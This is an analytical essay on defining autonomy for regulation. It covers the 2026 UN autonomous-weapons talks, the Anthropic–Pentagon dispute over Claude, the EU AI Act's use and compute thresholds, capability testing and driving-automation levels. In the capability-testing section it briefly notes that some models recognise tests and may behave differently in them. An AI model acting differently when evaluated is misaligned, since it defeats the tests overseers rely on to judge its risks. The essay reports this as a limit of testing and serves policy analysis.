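The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had thought the group might fail to agree, with the definition among the main obstacles. The consensus included Britain, France, Germany and China, whose earlier definitions had required understanding, learning or self-awareness, none of which a definition based on capability requires.

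Their agreement commits them to little. Turkey stated for the record that the paragraph was descriptive, that it left future understandings open, and that nothing in the text created new legal duties. But a government that now says autonomous weapons don't exist would have to explain why it accepted a definition that covers weapons already in service.

### Two tiers, and a phrase that kept moving

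The rest of the text divides autonomous weapons into two tiers. During the final week, Switzerland described them as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, session transcript).

The central prohibition in the July 2026 draft covered weapons whose effects in an attack users can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The ICRC supported it but acknowledged that it reflects the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. A state that already obeys the law would give up nothing, so the ICRC wanted to add two further limits, one on targeting people and one on targeting objects that are military only because of how they are used. An earlier draft had included the limit on objects, but it had since been removed.

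The draft required people to exercise judgement and control over weapons in the second tier, and listed four measures for doing so. The weapons also had to be tested in realistic and varied conditions, and to identify, select and attack targets predictably and reliably enough. A reviewer could use the definition to decide which weapons to examine, then run trials to measure how often each one makes errors such as mistaking a bus for a tank.

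The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" caused the most argument. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without such judgement and control. By December 2025 the chair had moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on rules specific to autonomous weapons.

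That move suited governments that deny any existing duty of human control. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, recounts that in March 2026 the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this was too weak. They had a point, because good faith is much harder for an inspector to assess than whether an operator had time to stop an attack.

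By September both in den Bosch and Turkey were speaking of "control and human judgement". In the new word order, "human" no longer clearly describes "control", which may be why the United States accepted the phrase. Turkey added that the phrase doesn't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said that human control was important but that each state should choose its own form of it.

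"Context-appropriate" sensibly allows the level of control to vary, since a gun needs less oversight in mid-ocean than near a port. But the term doesn't specify how much control any particular context requires, so a government can always say that its own arrangements were appropriate. For this reason, the ICRC asked states to keep the four measures in full.

Other provisions were cut in the last days. On 3 September, in den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations couldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute and that the result fell well below its expectations. It still called the agreed elements "a solid basis" for a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review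 Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting.

### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked the mandate because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

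The delegates instead gave the group of experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. They won't decide whether it will be binding until the drafting is finished. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted it, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

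Support for binding rules has grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. In November it used a looser test and counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But under a consensus rule, the number of supporters matters less than whether any state objects. States could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons might not join.

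States now share a description of autonomous weapons, but no binding rule uses it. Britain was in the opposite position in 2017, when its government had made a firm promise about a category that no weapon could qualify for.

### A mine, a ship's gun and a list of targets

Comparing three very different systems shows where the definitions agree. The mine is a simple one that explodes when someone steps on it, and Maven represents targeting software whose users approve each strike.

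| | Simple landmine | Phalanx in automatic mode | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Excluded by name | Operator-supervised autonomous; no senior review | Not autonomous, because an operator selects each target |
| ICRC | Autonomous in a very basic form | Autonomous, but acceptable within limits | Not autonomous |
| CCW text | Probably not covered, because it identifies nothing | Covered | Not covered while a person really decides |

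Mines are hard to classify because they have no computer, yet their users don't know who will step on them or when, which is the ICRC's concern. The Pentagon avoids the problem by excluding mines from its directive, along with unguided munitions and weapons that operators steer by hand, according to a GlobalSpec summary. This is reasonable because other rules already cover mines. A mine with sensors that can distinguish a tank from a lorry would be much harder to leave out of the CCW definition.

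Phalanx is an easier case, because all three definitions cover the gun in automatic mode and none would require its removal from ships. The directive exempts it from senior review, and it fits the ICRC's limits well because it fires at missiles, close to the ship and only for seconds at a time. In den Bosch interprets the CCW definition as covering the gun even when its crew has set it to wait for permission, because it is still capable of firing without permission.

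This largely answers the complaint that functional definitions include old weapons. They do, but a weapon can fit the definition and still be legal. Regulators can define the class broadly and then decide which weapons in it to restrict, based on their targets and where they are used.

There is little evidence on how often assessors agree, and nobody seems to have repeated Aiken's experiment with weapons lawyers and these three definitions. Her finding that people agree more on labels that describe what a system does is encouraging. The table gives some further support, because the definitions differ mostly over the mine and not over modern weapons. The hardest cases are homing missiles that pilots launch before the missile has found its target. The directive counts these as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the intended targets will be in front of the sensor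 when it switches on. Two assessors could therefore disagree about the same missile because they expected different tactics.

The definitions have broad coverage because they don't mention any technology. Before a weapon does harm, a reviewer can also check most of what the definitions require by giving the weapon a set of targets in a trial and seeing whether it fires without a further command.

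### When a person only approves

All three definitions are weakest when applied to a system like Maven. Under them, a system isn't autonomous if an officer approves each strike, even if software finds the target, ranks it and recommends the weapon. A force could therefore take a weapon out of the class by adding a button for approving strikes. If the officer presses it every few seconds and never refuses, the attacks will be much the same as without the button.

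The text from the UN talks closes part of this gap. Under it, setting a target's parameters beforehand doesn't count as intervention, so a commander who programs a drone to attack tanks and then leaves it alone hasn't made it semi-autonomous. But the text doesn't settle whether a hasty approval counts as intervention. Van Benthem had warned the Lords committee in 2023 that states would disagree about this.

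"Select" is just as ambiguous. The 2012 directive defined target selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", but much of the choosing happens before that decision. Suppose software reduces 10,000 vehicles to a list of 20 and an officer picks five of them. Under that definition, the officer selected the five targets, even though the software had already excluded 9,980 vehicles that the officer never saw. The list may also include a bus, and the officer may have no way to tell.

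It would be better for regulators to leave the definition alone and write separate rules for targeting software, because a definition that included any software that influences an attack would also cover radar screens and digital maps. The separate rules could require a force to record how long an officer spent on each approval, how often officers refused a recommendation and how many recommendations turned out to be wrong. Investigators would need the error rate as well as the refusal rate, because a refusal rate near zero might mean either that the software is rarely wrong or that nobody is checking it.

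One argument for accepting these gaps for now is that existing law already requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to verify the target, whatever software they use. A rule for autonomous weapons is most needed where no person makes that check. But in 2026 far more strikes seem to involve software recommendations that people approve than weapons that select their own targets, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could succeed and still leave most military AI unchanged.

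### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "fully autonomous weapons"

An undefined phrase can matter a great deal, as it did in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the model Claude. In Varella's account, Anthropic refused to change terms that ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons operating without human oversight.

Directive 3000.09 has no class called "fully autonomous weapons". What the phrase covers depends on whose definition one uses:

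| Reading of "fully autonomous weapon" | Supervised ship's gun in automatic mode | Drone that picks its own tanks, with no radio link | Software that recommends targets for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| British doctrine, 2017 | No | No, unless it understands intent | No |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Only if the supervision is too limited to be meaningful | Yes | No |
| Directive 3000.09, if it means any autonomous weapon system | Yes | Yes | No |
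| ICRC and the CCW text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's terms, as Varella describes them | Probably not, if the oversight is real | Yes | No |

Anthropic's refusal to let Claude run autonomous weapons didn't cover the model's work inside Maven, where it helped people who then approved strikes. Varella reports that the US military kept using Claude in the war on Iran during the dispute, until it could phase the model out. Someone who heard about the refusal might have wrongly concluded that Claude played no part in choosing targets.

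The two sides were arguing about the drone in the middle column, and perhaps about the gun. Varella quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the most advanced AI systems were too unreliable to run such weapons and that nobody yet had the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers. Like General Deverell's argument to the Lords, this is about error rates. It could stop being true if models improved, and it would apply equally to a weapon that the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous if its operators relied on Claude to identify what they were looking at.

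Using a model "for" a weapon could also mean several things. Claude might run on a drone, or it might choose targets from a distant server and send the drone their coordinates. The CCW definition covers both, because it treats components that work together as one system. It wouldn't cover using Claude to write the drone's software, which a company might well want to prohibit too.

A few hours after the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to the reported wording, which Varella quotes, OpenAI's system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive defines "autonomous weapons", but it uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than "human control". At the UN talks in early March, the US delegation rejected the words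 "human control". A lawyer could therefore argue that no department policy requires it, and that the clause restricts very little. The clause also depends on a policy that the Pentagon can change by itself, and in June the president ordered it to do so.

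## What categories have regulators of civilian AI used instead?

Weapons regulators deal with a fairly small group of machines, while civilian regulators have to decide whether their rules cover software that screens job applicants, drives cars, writes essays or searches for new drugs. Many civilian regulators have started from the term "artificial intelligence". Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that they should define the scope of their rules without using that term.

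### Six requirements for a legal definition

Schuett, a legal researcher, drew six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. He then checked existing definitions of AI against them, including the five in section 238(g) of the US defence act for 2019:

| A legal definition should | How definitions of AI do, in Schuett's view |
|---|---|
| Leave out what needs no regulation | They fail, because they include programs that play games |
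| Include what does need it | Some fail: if AI has to achieve its goals, a self-driving car that can't recognise pedestrians isn't AI |
| Be precise | They fail, because many compare machines with human intelligence, which is itself hard to define |
| Be understandable to non-experts | Debatable, because popular culture leads people to imagine AI as human |
| Be easy to apply | Debatable; a court can't run a Turing test in every case |
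| Survive technical progress | They pass, and some are decades old |

Precision matters legally because the US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law violates due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". The requirements largely overlap with the four tests of agreement, coverage, prediction and advance checking, but usefully add the need to survive technical progress.

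Courts interpret vague words all the time, but Schuett answered this objection by arguing that some words are vaguer than others and that "AI" is among the vaguest. Leaving the definition to judges would also just give them the same problem.

He recommended that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and name its causes: how developers build a system, what people use it for, or what it can do. None of these works perfectly alone. He acknowledged that a rule about reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, would still cover harmless game-playing programs, and that a rule about machines that can physically move things would apply equally to vending machines and industrial robots. He therefore suggested combining them, for example in a rule for face recognition systems trained on labelled examples and used by police.

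Schuett doubted that anyone could define general intelligence well enough for a law. He suggested regulating abilities that might lead to it, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defined as an agent's ability "to iteratively improve its own performance". This definition is too broad, a fault he found in others, because it would cover a spam filter that keeps learning from its mistakes.

### By use: the EU AI Act

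The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Unlike the scales that engineers and defence ministries use, the definition doesn't divide autonomy into numbered levels. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a program has enough autonomy to meet the definition if it takes what a person types in and generates an output that the person didn't exactly specify.

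Inference is the more important criterion because it is supposed to separate AI from ordinary software. The Commission excludes spreadsheets, customer databases and a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. It also excludes a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with rules its programmers wrote. Deep Blue, a famous AI system of the 1990s, worked roughly this way, so it might not count as AI in the EU. But the Commission's guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, so they could be used to support either classification of Deep Blue.

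The Commission suggests in its guidelines that many years of use are one sign that a program is too basic to count as AI. Schuett quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy's complaint that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more", and the guidelines come close to making this a legal test.

The law firm CMS's *“AI systems” within the meaning of the AI Act* attributes the difficulty to a conflict between flexibility for future technology and certainty for companies. The definition favours flexibility, which does limited harm because being classed as an AI system rarely creates duties by itself. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no duties under the Act. Schuett had described the word "AI" in the 2021 draft as an "empty shell", with lists of techniques and uses determining what the draft regulated. The final law dropped the list of techniques but kept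 the list of uses.

A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on that list, which includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Some AI in products such as medical devices is also high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document their systems and make human oversight possible, among other things.

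If a supermarket chain receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs, it might have software score them all and a manager read the top 50 and choose. Under the definitions for weapons, a targeting program that worked this way wouldn't be autonomous, because a person made the selection. EU officials take a stricter view of hiring. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, tells employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes the final decision. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that a provider can't call a system preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. The chain therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules just by having a manager approve the software's choices. Those rules don't apply to a program that uses the same technique to recommend recipes.

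This category helps predict who could get hurt and how, but it is less certain that assessors will agree on what belongs in it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offers worked examples but warns that they aren't exhaustive, and the phrase "materially influence" can be read in different ways. Nobody can judge from experience because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, partly because technical standards were late.

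The Act relies heavily on what the provider intends. Under the 2026 amendment, AI has a safety function if the provider means it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is solely for convenience or efficiency. This lets a company check early how its product will be classified, but also gives it a reason to understate what the product is for. The UN weapons talks rejected purpose as a test and chose capability. Purpose is harder still to apply to a general-purpose agent, which may summarise a report and later rank job applicants. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the Commission's draft addresses agentic systems.

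The EU also still sorts AI by technique. The EU amendment lists codes for the bodies that will inspect high-risk systems, with separate codes for rule-based systems, machine learning on text or images, and generative AI. Agents fall under "other emerging AI technologies". Separating the codes by technique makes sense because an inspector who can test an image classifier may not know how to test a language model, regardless of what either is used for.

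The EU AI Act excludes military, defence and national security systems, so its strict rules for software that recommends whom to hire have no equivalent for software that recommends whom to bomb. The reasons reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu are that public international law is better suited to regulating the use of lethal force, and that national security is the sole responsibility of member states. Image-recognition software that picks out vehicles for an army is therefore outside the Act, but would come under it if a police force started using it.

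### By computing power

A general-purpose model has no single use, so the EU needed another way to sort such models. The Act defines one as a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is close to what people mean by general AI and just as hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concluded that the tasks couldn't be listed and set a threshold for training compute instead. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

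The Act imposes heavier duties above a second threshold, 10²⁵ operations, where it presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers.

For many language models, a provider can estimate the total with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

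Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The six covers the arithmetic for each parameter and token, about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. The first two models below are the Commission's examples, and the third is imaginary:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Threshold passed |
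|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Neither |
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Both |

The smallest model passes a threshold that one six times its size doesn't, because it was trained on far more text. Training the largest would take 10,000 chips about four weeks, if each could do 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at half that speed on average. Providers' estimates may be off by up to 30%, so the largest model's true total could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁵ operations, on either side of the threshold.

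California and New York have set a higher computing threshold than the EU. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold. The imaginary model would have systemic-risk duties in the EU but fall well below the threshold in both states.

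These thresholds give regulators earlier warning than any other category of AI, because a company has to plan its computing power before training starts. The EU requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations, even if the model doesn't exist yet. Two assessors with the same records should also agree on whether a model is over the threshold, unless it is close to the line.

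The Commission calls computing power "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". For example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. A company whose model passes 10²⁵ can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it can't get the model out of that class by pointing to its safety measures. The Commission can also put a model trained with less computing power in that class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

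Thresholds like this become outdated, as American export controls on "high-performance computers" did in the 1990s. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. That standard rises every few months, but the 10²⁵ threshold stays the same, so models can pass it and still be far behind the best. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months.

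The threshold also misses some capable models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training. They can train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation, and the European Commission's guidelines don't require them to count the computing power used to train the large one. A model can also do better by working longer on each answer, which doesn't add to the computing power used in training.

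The Commission can change the threshold or add other measures. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review the threshold that year and leave work on the other criteria for systemic risk until later. According to Bertuzzi, it had not committed to an update by April, though experts and EU governments had urged one. Raising the threshold alone would remove the weaker models from the class but would not bring in the capable ones that already fall below it.

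### By tested capability

Regulators use computing power as a proxy for what a model can do, which is hard to measure. Some rules depend on capability directly, and they work best when the capability is specific.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that providers intend for making intimate images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. It also covers AI for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. The ban can therefore apply to an ordinary photo editor even if its provider never intended that use. An inspector can try the obvious requests, record how often the editor produces such images and check whether simple tricks get past its filters. The inspector doesn't need to know how general the model is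 or how much computing power went into it.

European data protection law has long used another capability, the ability to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects without human involvement. Schuett illustrates why this matters by comparing a virtual assistant that reminds its user of friends' birthdays with one that can buy things. Only the second can empty a bank account, and a tester can tell them apart in a minute.

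It is much harder to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The leading AI companies have written their own policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which they name dangerous abilities and promise stronger protections once a model has them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

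One way to run such a test is to give 100 volunteers internet access and another 100 both internet access and the model, then ask everyone to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. If 10 people in the first group succeed and 30 in the second, the model clearly helps. But someone has to decide beforehand how much help is too much. Under a company policy, that decision belongs to the company that wants to sell the model, which also runs the tests and can rewrite the policy.

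Capability tests predict danger better than any other category here because they measure something close to the danger itself. Agreeing on their results is harder, because a model's score depends on the tools and instructions testers give it, and some models recognise tests and may behave differently in them. The results also arrive after training, when someone could already steal the model. Officials can therefore use computing power to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide which of those models need restrictions.

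### By division of duties: the driving levels

The most successful ladder of autonomy is the one for cars. SAE International defines six levels, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise roughly like this:

| Level | What the car does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing automatically | Drive |
| 1 | Assists with a single function | Drive, with help |
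| 2 | Combines several automated functions | Stay engaged throughout |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Be ready to take over |
| 4 | Drives itself in specified conditions | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

Schuett notes that policymakers in both the US and the EU have adopted SAE's definitions of the levels of driving automation. These suit the law better than Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels because the important steps transfer a duty from the driver to the car. At Level 3 the car takes over watching the road, and at Level 4 the driver no longer has to be ready to step in as the backup.

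Suppose a car that can drive itself in slow motorway traffic hits the car in front while its driver is reading a newspaper. If the car is Level 2, the driver is at fault for not watching. Level 3 allows the driver to read, so investigators would ask whether the car had requested a takeover and left enough time for one. If it had and the driver kept reading, responsibility may shift back to the driver. Investigators can answer these questions from the car's records without deciding how intelligent the car is.

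The Defense Science Board's objections to levels of autonomy apply less to cars, because driving is one task, usually shared between one person and the machine. The levels also refer to stated conditions, so a car at Level 3 in a motorway jam may be at Level 0 in a village ten minutes later.

The driving levels still have weaknesses. Level 3 is prone to what engineers call the "out-of-the-loop" problem, because it relies on someone absorbed in a newspaper being able to take control in a few seconds. The levels also don't measure how well a system drives. A cautious shuttle on a fixed route and a reckless robotaxi can both be at Level 4, so regulators need crash rates as well. A manufacturer can also design a very capable system as Level 2 and leave the driver legally responsible for it, which makes a misleading name such as "Autopilot" more dangerous.

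Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the division of duties without the numbers. The Act says a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. British civilian law thus defines autonomy by whether a person has to watch, rather than by what the machine understands. Drafters could do the same for other machines, such as by requiring a named employee to check every payment above a certain amount that an office AI agent makes.

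### Scales that try to measure AI

Some researchers have tried to keep the idea of levels of AI and add the tests that the popular schemes lack. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They rate AI from one to five on each of nine human abilities, including language, social interaction, problem solving, vision and the handling of objects. The best systems of late 2024 were mostly at levels two and three. Those ratings are long out of date, but the method is still useful because separate scores can show a government that AI writes far better than it handles objects, which a single label such as "narrow" hides. However, the indicators compare AI in general with people, while a regulator has to decide about a particular product.

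The Google DeepMind paper that Lord Tarassenko recommended to the House of Lords classifies individual systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the thresholds for its middle levels: a "competent" general system does as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. The paper classifies AlphaGo, a narrow system, as a virtuoso.

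Percentiles are a clear improvement on Urban's calibers because they are measurable, but assessors still have to agree on which tasks to include. Suppose a model reaches the 95th percentile on 70 tasks out of 100 and the 10th on the rest. It counts as an expert because it does well on "most tasks". If another assessor replaces 25 of those 70 tasks with ones the model does badly, the same model falls below even the competent level. The scale works well for describing progress, but a company whose licence depended on it would dispute the choice of tasks.

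Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid a single overall level. They rate agents from zero to five on four properties: autonomy; efficacy, meaning how much an agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter; the complexity of the goals it can pursue; and generality. They openly adapted their autonomy scale from SAE's driving levels, and built their generality scale on the DeepMind paper. Their four examples come out like this:

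| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy, but only Claude can do anything outside a board game. The car is less general than either of them but much more capable of killing someone. A regulator can use each score for a different decision. High autonomy calls for closer monitoring and a way to override the agent, while high efficacy calls for stronger safety measures. Complex goals make it harder to verify that an agent is doing what people want. Generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough.

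The scores depend partly on the assessor's judgment. Efficacy is scored on a grid that combines an agent's impact with its environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a one because it can't change the rules of Go, although they credit it with "complete mastery" of the game. An assessor who treated mastery as comprehensive control of a simulated environment would give it a three on the same grid. A small explosive drone is even harder to score because its effects are local, which suggests a minor impact, but also permanent, which suggests a larger one.

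Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the framework as preliminary and want researchers to develop proper measurements. They also warn that an agent's profile can change even when the underlying model doesn't. If a company gives its office agent access to the company bank account, the agent's efficacy rises immediately and earlier assessments are out of date. They suggest reassessing agents regularly in each setting where people use them, which would be slower and more expensive than classifying a model once.
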